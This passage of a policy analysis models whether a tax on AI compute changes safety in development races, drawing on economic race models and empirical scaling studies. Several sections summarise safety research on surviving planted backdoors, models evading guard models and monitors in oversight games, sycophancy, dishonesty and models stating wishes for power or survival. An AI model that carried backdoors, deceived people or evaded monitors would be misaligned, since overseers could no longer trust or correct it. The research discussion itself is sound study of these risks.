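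$$s=A\left(\frac{x_s}{k}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{Bx_p^{\beta}}{k^{\beta}}\right)^{-\theta}=\left(A\,k^{\theta\beta-\alpha}\right)x_s^{\alpha}\left(Bx_p^{\beta}\right)^{-\theta}$$

The price now appears only in a factor multiplying *A*, so an equal tax has the same effect on developers' spending and safety as a change in the productivity of safety work. The exponent includes −α because each dollar buys less safety compute, and θβ because everyone's systems are less capable. If α = θβ, the tax is neutral. This remains true if developers differ in *A*, *B* or their disaster losses, or disagree about how productive safety work is, as long as they share the same exponents.

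Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute. The odds against disaster start at four to one, and a tax then doubles the price of compute. If nobody changes their spending, the odds are multiplied by 0.71 when θ is 0, by 1 when θ is 1 and by 1.41 when θ is 2. The table also shows the result after two identical developers have adjusted their spending, assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster and that developers lose nothing beyond the prize if one happens.

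| θ | Safety compute needed to keep the same odds when performance compute doubles | Chance of safety before the tax | After the tax, same spending | After the tax, new equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same amount | 80% | 74% | 75% |
| 1 | Twice as much | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | Four times as much | 80% | 85% | 81% |

When θ is 0, a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one. Safety then depends only on how much safety work developers can afford, which the tax reduces.

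When θ is 1, the odds depend on the ratio of safety compute to performance compute. A developer that always devotes a tenth of its compute to safety is equally safe at any scale, so a tax that reduces both uses in the same proportion doesn't change the odds.

When θ is 2, a developer that doubles its performance compute has to quadruple its safety compute to stay equally safe. Cutting both by the same proportion therefore makes the world safer.

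These effects are small for a more realistic tax of 25 percent. If spending stayed the same, the chance of safety would be 78, 80 or 82 percent. With these square roots and any θ between 0 and 2, this tax changes the chance of safety by at most three percentage points before developers adjust, whatever the starting odds.

The benefit at high θ depends on the race ending with less capable systems. If the race instead ends when someone reaches a fixed level of performance, and developers keep spending the same number of dollars per year in the same proportions, they take *k* times as long to accumulate the same compute for each purpose. The odds at the finish are then the same as without the tax, for any θ.

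### How developers respond

In the last column of the table, developers undo part of the tax's effect. When θ is 0, each spends 16 percent more on safety and 6 percent less on performance, which recovers some of the lost protection. When θ is 2, each spends 27 percent more on performance and 5 percent less on safety, which gives up most of the gain. (Performance compute still falls by 36 percent, because its price has doubled.)

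This is risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of a related model with Trager, uses it to explain why safety breakthroughs can reduce risk less than expected. Once systems are safer, a developer can take more risk to get ahead of its rivals. In that model, competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a breakthrough and, under restrictive assumptions, even leave total risk higher than before. However, safety improvements always help when developers are already pushing performance as far as is practical, because they can't turn the extra safety into speed.

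If responses were strong enough to reverse the effect of a change in *A*, Claim 1 would be false. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the restatement in dollars makes it possible to rule this out when only the winner can cause a disaster. Suppose identical developers spend something on both uses, θ is not negative and α is at most 1. Rearranging the safety equation gives the productivity needed to sustain any given odds:

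$$A\,k^{\theta\beta-\alpha}=s\,x_s^{-\alpha}\left(Bx_p^{\beta}\right)^{\theta}$$

In equilibrium, the last dollar spent on safety adds one dollar to a developer's expected payoff, which makes safety spending proportional to *s*/(1 + *s*)². A 1 percent rise in *s* therefore raises *x<sub>s</sub>* by less than 1 percent, so the first two factors on the right together rise with *s*. Performance spending never falls as *s* rises, because a safer prize is worth more and extra performance lowers the odds less. The whole right-hand side therefore rises with *s*, so higher productivity always goes with higher odds, and the tax makes the world safer exactly when θβ exceeds α, for any number of developers.

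Jensen and colleagues find that giving a single developer cheap enough compute can make disaster as unlikely as a regulator wants, provided disaster would harm developers beyond the loss of the prize. The rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller discount can make things worse. An equal tax has neither effect because every developer still faces the same price.

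### Safety work that needs other inputs

Safety also takes researchers' time, which a compute tax does not make more expensive. If safety work always spends a share *a<sub>s</sub>* of its budget on compute, and performance work a share *a<sub>p</sub>*, the tax multiplies safety productivity by

$$k^{\,a_p\theta\beta-a_s\alpha}$$

Changing only the budget shares can change the sign of the exponent. With α and β again at 0.5 and θ at 0.8, doubling the price of compute lowers odds of four to one to 3.7 to one if both kinds of work spend their whole budgets on compute. If safety work instead spends half its budget on people, the same tax raises the odds to 4.4 to one. A compute tax is therefore more likely to help if safety work depends less on compute than capability work does.

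Gan makes an assumption of this kind and does not estimate the returns to safety compute. In that model, half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the *share* of compute that goes to safety. A lab that quadruples its safety share learns only 1.5 times as fast. A tax that reduced a lab's total compute but not its safety share would not slow this learning.

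### Measuring the cost of staying safe

In 2023, Jensen and colleagues had little evidence about how safety scales. They cited two papers from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that results on some safety benchmarks follow a power law in compute. One of the papers found that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly with size. That work predates today's reasoning models and agents, and is now mainly of historical interest.

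Jensen's summary suggests something better to measure. If safety needs a growing *portion* of compute as systems become more capable, a higher price is likely to help. In the model, keeping the odds fixed requires safety compute to grow as

$$X_s\propto X_p^{\,\theta\beta/\alpha}$$

If the exponent is above 1, the portion grows and the tax makes systems safer, and if it is below 1, the opposite happens.

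The closest measurement is in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which estimates how the compute needed to reduce a particular failure to a fixed rate grows with model size. The exponent of that growth is roughly the exponent above if a model's original training compute is proportional to its size, as it was for the Pythia models in the table.

| Failure to correct | Models | Exponent | What an equal tax would do |
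|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers fooled by adversarial attacks | Pythia, up to 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | Reduce safety |
| False answers to common questions | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | Reduce safety |
| Stated wishes for power, wealth or survival | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | Reduce safety |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.83 to 0.89 | Undetermined |
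| A planted backdoor with a known trigger | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | 1.01 | Undetermined |
| A planted backdoor with an unknown trigger | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | Could not be estimated | Unknown |

The Pythia figures come from other researchers' data on classifiers they had trained to resist attacks. Cutting the success rate of attacks to below 10 percent took about 0.3 percent of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03 percent for the largest. For Qwen2.5, Canale trained small add-ons to correct each failure and counted the examples needed.

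Taken at face value, the clear results favour cheap compute, but they imply that a tax would do only slight harm. With an exponent of 0.60 and an α of 0.5, a 25 percent tax would lower the chance of safety from 80 percent to 79.3 percent if spending stayed the same.

There are good reasons not to extend these exponents to the largest models. The compute needed to correct false answers and risky preferences rose faster among the larger Qwen models than among the smaller ones. At 72 billion parameters, Canale's exploratory estimates of the local exponents are 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky preferences, with wide margins of error, so a neutral tax is quite possible at that size. Canale also proves that if the total compute needed is a sum of different power laws, an exponent fitted to small models will be too low for large ones, because the fastest-growing term eventually makes up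 most of the total. The Pythia exponent may also be too low because the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which probably inflated the compute they used.

Canale's measurements also leave out the compute used to find failures, although testing took between 45 and 71 percent of the computing time for Qwen models with at least 3 billion parameters. The backdoor results suggest how much this could matter. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size when the defender knew the trigger, but the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes when the defender did not. Concerns about advanced AI are mostly about failures that nobody has found yet, and there is no exponent to use for those.

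### Safer plans and more dangerous plans

The answer can also depend on what counts as safe. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, asked language models to plan tasks for robots. A typical task is to put down a knife when a child is nearby, and the model can plan to leave it on a table or shut it in a drawer. Across 18 open models, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of workable plans by 26.8 percentage points, but raised the share of plans that avoided danger, workable or not, by only 4.5 points.

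By the second measure, larger models are slightly safer. The share of plans that avoided danger rose from 41 percent for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 52 percent for the one with 405 billion. This implies that halving a model's size lowers the odds of a harmless plan by about 6 percent, which is close to neutral. But a robot can't carry out a plan that doesn't work, and the share of tasks for which the model produced a workable and dangerous plan rose from roughly 0.3 percent to 25 percent. If that is the relevant risk, smaller models are much safer, and a tax that held back capability would help.

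The comparison cannot separate α from θ, because nobody held safety effort constant across the models. Training choices also seem to matter more than size. Three proprietary reasoning models avoided danger in 71 to 81 percent of their plans, while no open model exceeded 57 percent.

The same problem affects comparisons of honesty and sycophancy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models say things they don't believe under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with factual accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60), which the paper attributes largely to design decisions and fine-tuning. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than its smaller one (1.94 against 1.71), but in the next generation the larger model was slightly less sycophantic (1.46 against 1.53). Since the direction reversed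 between generations, sycophancy is unlikely to have a stable relationship with compute.

### Overseers that also run on compute

Developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. An equal tax would weaken both the monitor and the system it monitors, so the tax's effect on safety depends on which of them gains more from general ability.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how oversight changes with general ability in four games between a model acting as a guard and another trying to evade it. In a version of the game Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the guards improved faster. In debates before an AI judge and in a simulated escape from a laboratory, stronger guards did better while stronger evaders did not. In those three games, a tax that lowered both models' general ability by the same number of rating points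 would make oversight less reliable. In the fourth game, evaders hid malicious code in programs and guards tried to find it. The evaders gained more from general ability than the guards did, so the same tax would make oversight more reliable.

Even that exception is less clear than it seems. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models were better at writing malicious code that worked, but no better at hiding working malicious code. The models in all four games were also told to play a role, so the results may be weak evidence about systems with their own reasons to evade oversight.

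OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) studied monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The monitors caught more when they were larger or reasoned for longer, so this kind of safety uses taxed compute. A developer can also make monitoring easier by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is slightly less capable and needs more compute to run. OpenAI calls this cost a "monitorability tax", and a compute tax would increase it.

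On the other hand, larger models were harder to monitor at the same level of capability, as one would expect if θ were positive. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) also reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. But training methods have changed along with capability, so this trend doesn't give a value for θ either.

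The evidence therefore does not show whether θ is above or below α/β. It is probably below for known failures in small and medium-sized models, and in that case a tax would do slight harm. θ could well be above α/β for hidden failures in the most capable systems.

### Exempting safety work

A government doesn't need to know θ precisely if it can avoid taxing safety compute. The −α then disappears from the exponent, and the tax multiplies safety productivity by *k*<sup>θβ</sup>, which is below 1 only if more capable systems are easier to make safe. In the earlier example with a doubled price and unchanged spending, the chance of safety would stay at 80 percent when θ is 0, and rise to 85 percent when θ is 1 and 89 percent when θ is 2.

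In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen similarly doubts that price changes alone are a promising way to improve safety, and prefers discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. Either policy would require officials to distinguish safety work from capability work, and developers would have a reason to label as much of their research as possible "safety".

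## Fixed compute stocks and the shifting of compute between uses

Developers cannot always choose how much compute they have. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, according to the share filing that Gan cites. The filing also describes this compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company can direct to research, customers or internal work. For a developer with a fixed budget, a 25 percent tax amounts to losing 20 percent of the pool, and the developer must then decide which activities get less.

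### Dividing fixed resources between speed and safety

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can use their resources for only two things, speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down.

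More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of doom once it arrives. The effect on risk changes sign at a critical number of racing firms. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, while above it, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

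When there are fewer firms, extra resources may improve safety, because firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). A tax that shrinks every firm's resources should therefore raise the risk of doom given AGI when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and lower it when there are more. At the critical number, a small tax should not change that risk. AGI arrives later in all three cases.

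A simpler race than theirs shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose each of *n* firms has resources *R*, spends a share *u* on speed and spends the rest on safety. It reaches AGI at a rate of *Ru* per year, and its system then causes doom with probability *u*. A safe win is worth *V* to the winner, doom costs every firm *D*, and firms discount the future at a rate *r*. Firm *i*'s expected payoff is

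$$\frac{u_i(1-u_i)V-\sum_j u_j^2D}{r/R+\sum_j u_j}$$

Resources appear only in the term *r*/*R*, so taking resources from every firm has the same effect as making every firm more impatient. If *D* equals *V*, identical firms choose the *u* that solves

$$\frac{r}{R}(1-4u)+(n-1)u-(3n-1)u^2=0$$

With three firms, the solution is 1/4 whatever *R* is, so three is the critical number in this example. The table shows the effect of a tax that doubles the price of compute, which halves *R* from 0.5 to 0.25. The discount rate is 5 percent a year.

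| Number of firms | Risk of doom given AGI | Expected time to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.4% to 22.1% | 4.7 to 9.0 years |
| 3 | 25% before and after | 2.7 to 5.3 years |
| 5 | 28.2% to 28.0% | 1.4 to 2.9 years |

With fewer resources, AGI is further away and discounting matters more. Two firms expect to gain from AGI, so they dislike the longer wait and put a larger share of their remaining resources into speed. Five firms expect to lose from AGI, whoever builds it, so they welcome the wait and put a smaller share into speed.

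Even such a large tax changes the risk very little. No tax of any size could raise the risk above 25 percent with two firms or lower it below 25 percent with five. The delay matters more, since with two firms the probability of doom within ten years falls from 19 to 15 percent, although AGI is slightly more dangerous when it comes.

In this example, the tax makes two firms worse off and five better off, because it postpones something that the five expect to lose from. Developers' attitudes to an equal tax might therefore indicate which side of the critical number they are on. But executives have many other reasons to support or oppose a policy in public. In the Harris School's account, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may favour common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals.

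Dziuda concludes that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". The alternative is to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability. In an industry with few developers, this would mean supporting them, which is nearly the opposite of taxing their compute.

### A third use for compute

Real developers can also take compute away from their customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three labs that each choose a constant share *x* of their compute for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

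The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, advances at the rate

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

Here *K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *xK* is the compute used for capability research. The factor φ(*F*) rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up research. A lab that uses half of its compute for capability research finishes in 18 months.

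Danger comes partly from having a powerful model in use, which adds risk every month, and partly from each new step in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff period as a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. A lab that finishes at time *T* and wins the prize with probability *p* has an expected payoff of

$$e^{-H}\,e^{-rT}\,(\Pi p+B)$$

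The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, and the second discounts for the wait. Π is the prize, and *B* is the business a lab keeps whether it wins or loses. A lab's odds of winning depend on the gaps between arrival dates, as described earlier.

In equilibrium, each lab's research share satisfies

$$V(x)=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

(*V* no longer stands for the prize.) The left side is what a lab would gain in safety from one more month, and the right side is the least that would persuade it to wait:

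- *V*(*x*) is the value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard that a month's delay would remove. A slower lab has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to danger at each level. With half of compute in research, the net benefit is 8.3 percent a month, so a month's delay lowers *H* by 0.083.
- *Nr* is the cost of waiting for the payoff, scaled up by the number of labs, *N*. The discount rate *r* is 0.25 percent a month. With three labs, each contributes a third of the industry's hazard. A lab that slows down alone therefore removes only a third as much danger as all three would, and the value of a month has to be three times as large to justify the wait. This term is 0.75 percent.
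- κ(*N* − 1)π is the cost of falling behind in the contest. κ is the sensitivity of the odds to a month's head start, *N* − 1 is the number of rivals, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. At Gan's values of 0.075, 2 and 0.5, this term is 7.5 percent.

The two terms on the right add up to about 8.3 percent. The labs would slow down if they put more than half of their compute into research, because the benefits of a month's delay would then outweigh the drawbacks, and they would speed up if they put in less.

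### How the labs cancel the tax

A tax with price factor *k* reduces every lab's compute from *K* to *K*/*k*. Capability now depends on *xK*/*k*, so a lab with a research share *x* arrives when an untaxed lab with a share *x*/*k* would have arrived. It also faces the same hazard, because safety learning in this model depends on the *share* of compute that goes to safety, which hasn't changed. The equilibrium condition becomes

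$$V\!\left(\frac{x}{k}\right)=Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

The tax does not change anything on the right side of the equation, so the labs restore *x*/*k* to 50 percent. Under a 25 percent tax, they do this by raising the research share *x* from 50 to 62.5 percent. They arrive on the same date and with the same risk as they would without the tax.

The next table shows where 100 units of compute go.

| | Before the tax | After the tax, labs adjust | After the tax, research share held at 50% |
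|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Safety research | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Customers | 45 | 26 | 36 |
| Arrival | 18 months | 18 months | 19.3 months |
| Probability of catastrophe | 75% | 75% | About 72% |

Customers lose 19 of the 20 units. This loss doesn't itself lower the labs' payoff, which includes neither revenue from customers nor the cost of compute. Before the tax, the labs could have freely moved customers' compute into research. They held back only because a faster takeoff would have been too dangerous, so the tax removes compute that they had already chosen not to use for the race. Gan has to hold the safety share fixed because labs that were free to choose would move customers' compute into safety research.

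Even a lab that paid the tax alone could raise its research share to 62.5 percent and arrive at the same time as its untaxed rivals. This is hard to believe of a real company, which suggests that the missing revenue matters a great deal.

Even without any adjustment, the delay would be modest. The pace of research is proportional to the square root of compute, so a 20 percent cut slows it by about 11 percent at any given level of capability. Growth in compute offsets part of this, because the slowed lab has more compute by the time it reaches later stages. If compute did not grow, the delay would be 2.1 months instead of 1.3. If the tax applied only to compute added after the takeoff period began, the delay would be 0.8 months, because chips already installed would not be taxed.

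### When the labs run out of customers' compute

The labs can no longer fully offset the tax once they have moved all the compute that served customers to research. With safety research at 5 percent, the research share cannot exceed 95 percent, which it reaches when *k* is 1.9, a tax of 90 percent. Higher taxes cause delay, which is slight at first. A tax that doubled the price of compute would move arrival from 18 to 18.3 months, and one that tripled it would move arrival to 20.7 months.

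The limit would be lower for labs that already put more of their compute into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of the compute disclosures they want companies to publish, in which capability research takes 64 percent, customers get 19 percent and 7 percent sits idle. Such a company could offset a tax of up to about 40 percent by drawing on its customers' compute and its idle chips.

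The effect of a 25 percent tax also depends heavily on the number of labs. Gan calculates that two labs would put 11 percent of their compute into research, while four would put in the full 95 percent.

| Number of labs | Research share | Arrival | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% to 14% | 27.7 months before and after | 53% before and after |
| 3 | 50% to 62.5% | 18 months before and after | 75% before and after |
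| 4 | 95% before and after | 14.6 to 15.7 months | 81% to about 79% |

With four labs, each already uses 95 percent of its compute for research, which is the limit. They can't move any more compute from customers to research to offset the tax, so it delays them from the start. The length of the takeoff has a similar effect. If Gan keeps the sensitivity of the contest the same but assumes that takeoff lasts 12 months at a 50 percent research share, three labs also race at the 95 percent limit.

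When there are few developers, a tax probably raises the risk in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, while in Gan's model it changes nothing until the tax is very high. In both models, a tax is more likely to reduce risk when there are many developers.

### Adding revenue and costs

When demand for compute exceeds capacity, as it has at Anthropic, a company loses sales by moving compute away from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan sets the value of customer services as the square root of the compute behind them, so each unit taken away reduces that value by more than the last. If labs cared about this value, they would not offset the tax in full. Cutting customers from 45 units to 26 makes the last unit they receive 32 percent more valuable, so restoring research to 50 units would take away more value from customer services than it would add to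 research.

A rough calculation adds this kind of revenue to the labs' payoff and adjusts the contest so that they still choose a 50 percent research share without the tax. With the tax, the share rises to between about 54 and 62.5 percent, with smaller increases when customers matter more to the labs. Arrival is delayed by at most 0.8 months. Customer revenue therefore makes a delay possible, but the labs still protect research by giving customers a smaller share of their compute.

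Compute costs also discourage research if labs can choose how much compute to buy. Each unit of research then costs 25 percent more, because labs have no fixed stock of customers' compute to draw on for free. By a similar calculation, this delays arrival by up to about 1.1 months. The effect applies only to compute that a lab has not yet ordered or can still cancel. If a lab must pay for its compute and the tax either way, those costs give it no reason to do less research.

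Hardware could also limit the adjustment. Anthropic warns in its filing that if its needs change, its infrastructure may be poorly suited to them. Chips installed to serve customers might be less useful for training, in which case labs could not move 12.5 percent of their compute into research without some loss.

The neutral result for risk also assumes that safety learning does not grow with total compute, which Gan lists among the model's limits. Suppose instead that learning depends on the *amount* of safety compute, with the same square-root returns as before. Cutting safety research from 5 units to 4 would then slow learning by about 5 percent. If the labs still arrived in month 18, the tax would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 77 percent.

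Absorbing the tax this way also makes poor use of what customers give up. By the square-root measure, if labs fully offset the tax, customers lose 24 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff period, with no gain in safety. In Gan's calculations for a single regulated lab, giving up 11.5 percent would allow enough extra safety research, much of it early on, to cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. That requires a regulator who can control how compute is used, and a tax on all compute does not provide that control.

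### Limiting research instead of compute

The common rule that Gan compares with racing sets one research share for every lab. No lab can gain a head start under such a rule, so the contest term disappears. The industry also counts all of the hazard that its speed creates, not a third of it. The condition for the best common share is therefore

$$V(x)=r$$

A month's delay now has to be worth only 0.25 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the race. The best share is 0.06 percent of compute, which gives the 69-month takeoff period and 6 percent probability of catastrophe mentioned earlier. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best share is 7.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent.

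The 18 months and the 75 percent in this illustrative scenario come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The full-offset result depends much less on these inputs, since it holds at any level of risk as long as the labs' odds and hazard depend on compute only through research and the labs have not reached their limit.

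A tax would have to be very large to match the common rule, because it slows research only after customers have lost all their compute. To reduce research as much as a 7.7 percent research share would, the tax would have to multiply the price of compute by about 12. Matching a 0.06 percent share would take a factor of roughly 1,600. Customers get 87 percent of each lab's compute with a 7.7 percent research share, but none under the equivalent tax.

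The rule has to apply to every lab. If only one lab adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent.

Larsen and Dean propose a policy of this type. Independent auditors would verify how each company uses its compute, and a cap would move compute from capability research to serving customers, safety research and other uses. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to establish a more lasting policy. Gan's formula gives a shorter delay of 7.4 months for a cut from 50 to 15 percent. A tax would have to multiply the price of compute by more than six to cause the same delay.

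A cap would also make a tax more effective, because labs at the cap could not respond by raising their research share. In Gan's model, a 25 percent tax would delay arrival by a further 1.5 months with a 15 percent cap in place, but not at all without the cap. Rules that reserve compute for safety can have a similar effect. Gan finds that if every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research, the labs would use the other 75 percent for capability research. The same tax would then move arrival from 15.8 to 17 months, because the labs would have no compute left to shift from customers to research.

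## Discounting, safety progress and the length of the delay

If an equal tax halves every developer's speed, a two-year race takes four years, but its events happen in the same order. For the developers alone, this only changes the unit of time. However, interest, danger from systems already in use and safety research that needs little compute still accumulate at the same yearly rate. More of each therefore accumulates per step of development, and any of them can change what developers choose.

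### Races with random finishing dates

In the simplest race where time matters, each developer could finish at any moment. Developer *i*'s arrival rate, ρ<sub>*i*</sub>, is its chance per year of finishing, given that nobody has finished yet. Economists have studied research races like this since Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980). The odds and the wait are

$$\text{chance of winning}=\frac{\rho_i}{\sum_j \rho_j}\qquad\qquad \text{expected wait}=\frac{1}{\sum_j \rho_j}$$

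If two developers each have an arrival rate of 0.5 a year, each wins half the time, after an average wait of one year. A tax that halves both rates doubles the average wait to two years and leaves the odds even.

Discounting breaks this neutrality slightly. If developers discount the future at a rate *r*, developer *i*'s stake in the race is worth

$$\frac{\rho_i}{r+\sum_j \rho_j}\,V$$

At a discount rate of 5 percent, halving the arrival rates lowers each developer's stake from 0.476 to 0.455 of the prize.

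A smaller stake alone would not change how careful developers are. But with discounting, skimping on safety both improves a developer's odds of winning and benefits it by bringing the prize forward. In a slower race, the same percentage gain in speed brings the prize forward by more months. Suppose Alder and Birch are identical, lose nothing in a disaster except the prize, and would each have an arrival rate of 1.5 a year without precautions. Under their usual safety rule, they slow themselves to about 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 34.3 percent. A 25 percent tax raises it to 34.6 percent, and a tax that halves their speed raises it to 35.2 percent. Discounting can also have the opposite effect, as it did in the earlier example of five firms that expected to lose from AGI and so welcomed the delay.

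Discounting has even less effect on spending. Suppose each developer pays for all its compute at the start, and an outlay of *x* buys an arrival rate of *bx*/*k*. Its expected payoff is then

$$\frac{x_i}{kr/b+\sum_j x_j}\,V-x_i$$

The price factor *k* appears only as a multiplier of the discount rate, so a 25 percent tax changes spending as much as raising the discount rate from 5 to 6.25 percent. With a prize of 100 dollars, and *b* set so that 25 dollars buys an arrival rate of 0.5 without the tax, the tax lowers each developer's spending from 24.94 to 24.91 dollars.

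Running costs matter more. If developers pay for compute every year until somebody wins, a slower race costs them more. Suppose Alder and Birch each spend a fixed 10 a year on a race for a prize of 100. The 25 percent tax then raises the probability of disaster from 39.5 to 40.8 percent, because finishing early also saves money. This incentive to finish early disappears if a developer has committed to paying for the compute whether or not the race is over.

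### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a constant risk per unit of time of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

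Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A*<sub>1</sub> and a rival at *A*<sub>2</sub> earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1-\beta A_2}$$

A firm's profits rise with its own progress (α) and fall with its rival's (β). Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader either waits for it or first races some distance ahead, whichever is more profitable.

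Suppose the hazard, *h*, is the same at any height above the threshold. Two firms that start level on the threshold can race, which makes their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) but exposes them to *h*. So pacing together pays at least as much as racing together if

$$h\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

Racing is still an equilibrium until *h* exceeds (1 − *g*)α, because a leader that slows to the speed of safety against a rival that always races gives up that much profit growth. This cutoff is higher than (1 − *g*)(α − β). Between the two cutoffs, both patterns are equilibria, and the firms' choices depend on what they expect of each other.

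### Lowering the speed limit

A compute tax might lower the firms' maximum speed from 1 to *m*, still above *g*. If speed is proportional to compute and budgets are fixed, a 25 percent tax gives *m* = 0.8. If time is rescaled so that a racing firm again gains one point of capability per unit, safety progress becomes *g*/*m*, the hazard becomes *h*/*m* and the discount rate becomes *r*/*m*, all higher than before. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress and a higher hazard favour pacing. A higher discount rate favours racing, but only if the hazard grows with height above the threshold.

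With a constant hazard, then, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs. Converted back to ordinary time, they become

$$(m-g)(\alpha-\beta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(m-g)\alpha$$

Both cutoffs are lower than before, so pacing becomes possible and racing stops being an equilibrium at lower hazards. The next table uses illustrative, not estimated, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5). With these values, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and from 1 to 0.6.

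| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium at full speed | Equilibrium with speed cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Racing | Racing |
| 0.4 | Racing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.55 | Racing or pacing | Racing or pacing |
| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Pacing |

An equal tax can therefore change developers' choices here even though it never changes which firm is ahead.

If the hazard grows with height, the higher discount rate pulls towards racing, but it never outweighs the other two effects. To see why, let *v* = *m* − *g* be the speed at which racing firms pull away from safety, and let λ(*D*) be the hazard at height *D*. For two firms level on the threshold, racing forever is worth the following multiple of current profits:

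$$\int_0^\infty \exp\Big(-\big[r-g(\alpha-\beta)\big]t+v(\alpha-\beta)t-\int_0^t\lambda(vs)\,ds\Big)\,dt$$

Fudenberg and Koh assume that each extra unit of height adds no more hazard than the one before. This makes the expression convex in *v*, so it can't rise and then fall as *v* increases. When *v* is close to zero, racing is worth no more than pacing, since it brings almost no extra growth. So if racing is no better than pacing at the old speed, it is no better at any lower speed above *g*. A similar argument shows that a lower speed limit never restores racing as an equilibrium.

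The benefit can be smaller than a constant hazard would suggest, though. In the same example, Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that rises in proportion to height, which is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9. Cutting speed by a fifth lowers this equivalent hazard to 0.59, because slower firms stay closer to the threshold. That is just below the upper cutoff of 0.6, so racing remains an equilibrium, whereas a constant hazard of 0.9 would have ruled it out.

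Slower development also makes secrecy less of a threat to pacing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see each other's models only after a fixed lag, which lets a firm that breaks away build a lead before its rival responds. They measure time in units of how long an untaxed racing firm takes to gain one point of capability. With a constant hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 3, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 0.04. When development is a fifth slower, that limit rises to 0.69.

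These results depend on the tax leaving *g* unchanged. If safety research also needs taxed compute, *g* might fall by a fifth as well, from 0.5 to 0.4, and the cutoffs would then fall only to 0.4 and 0.8.

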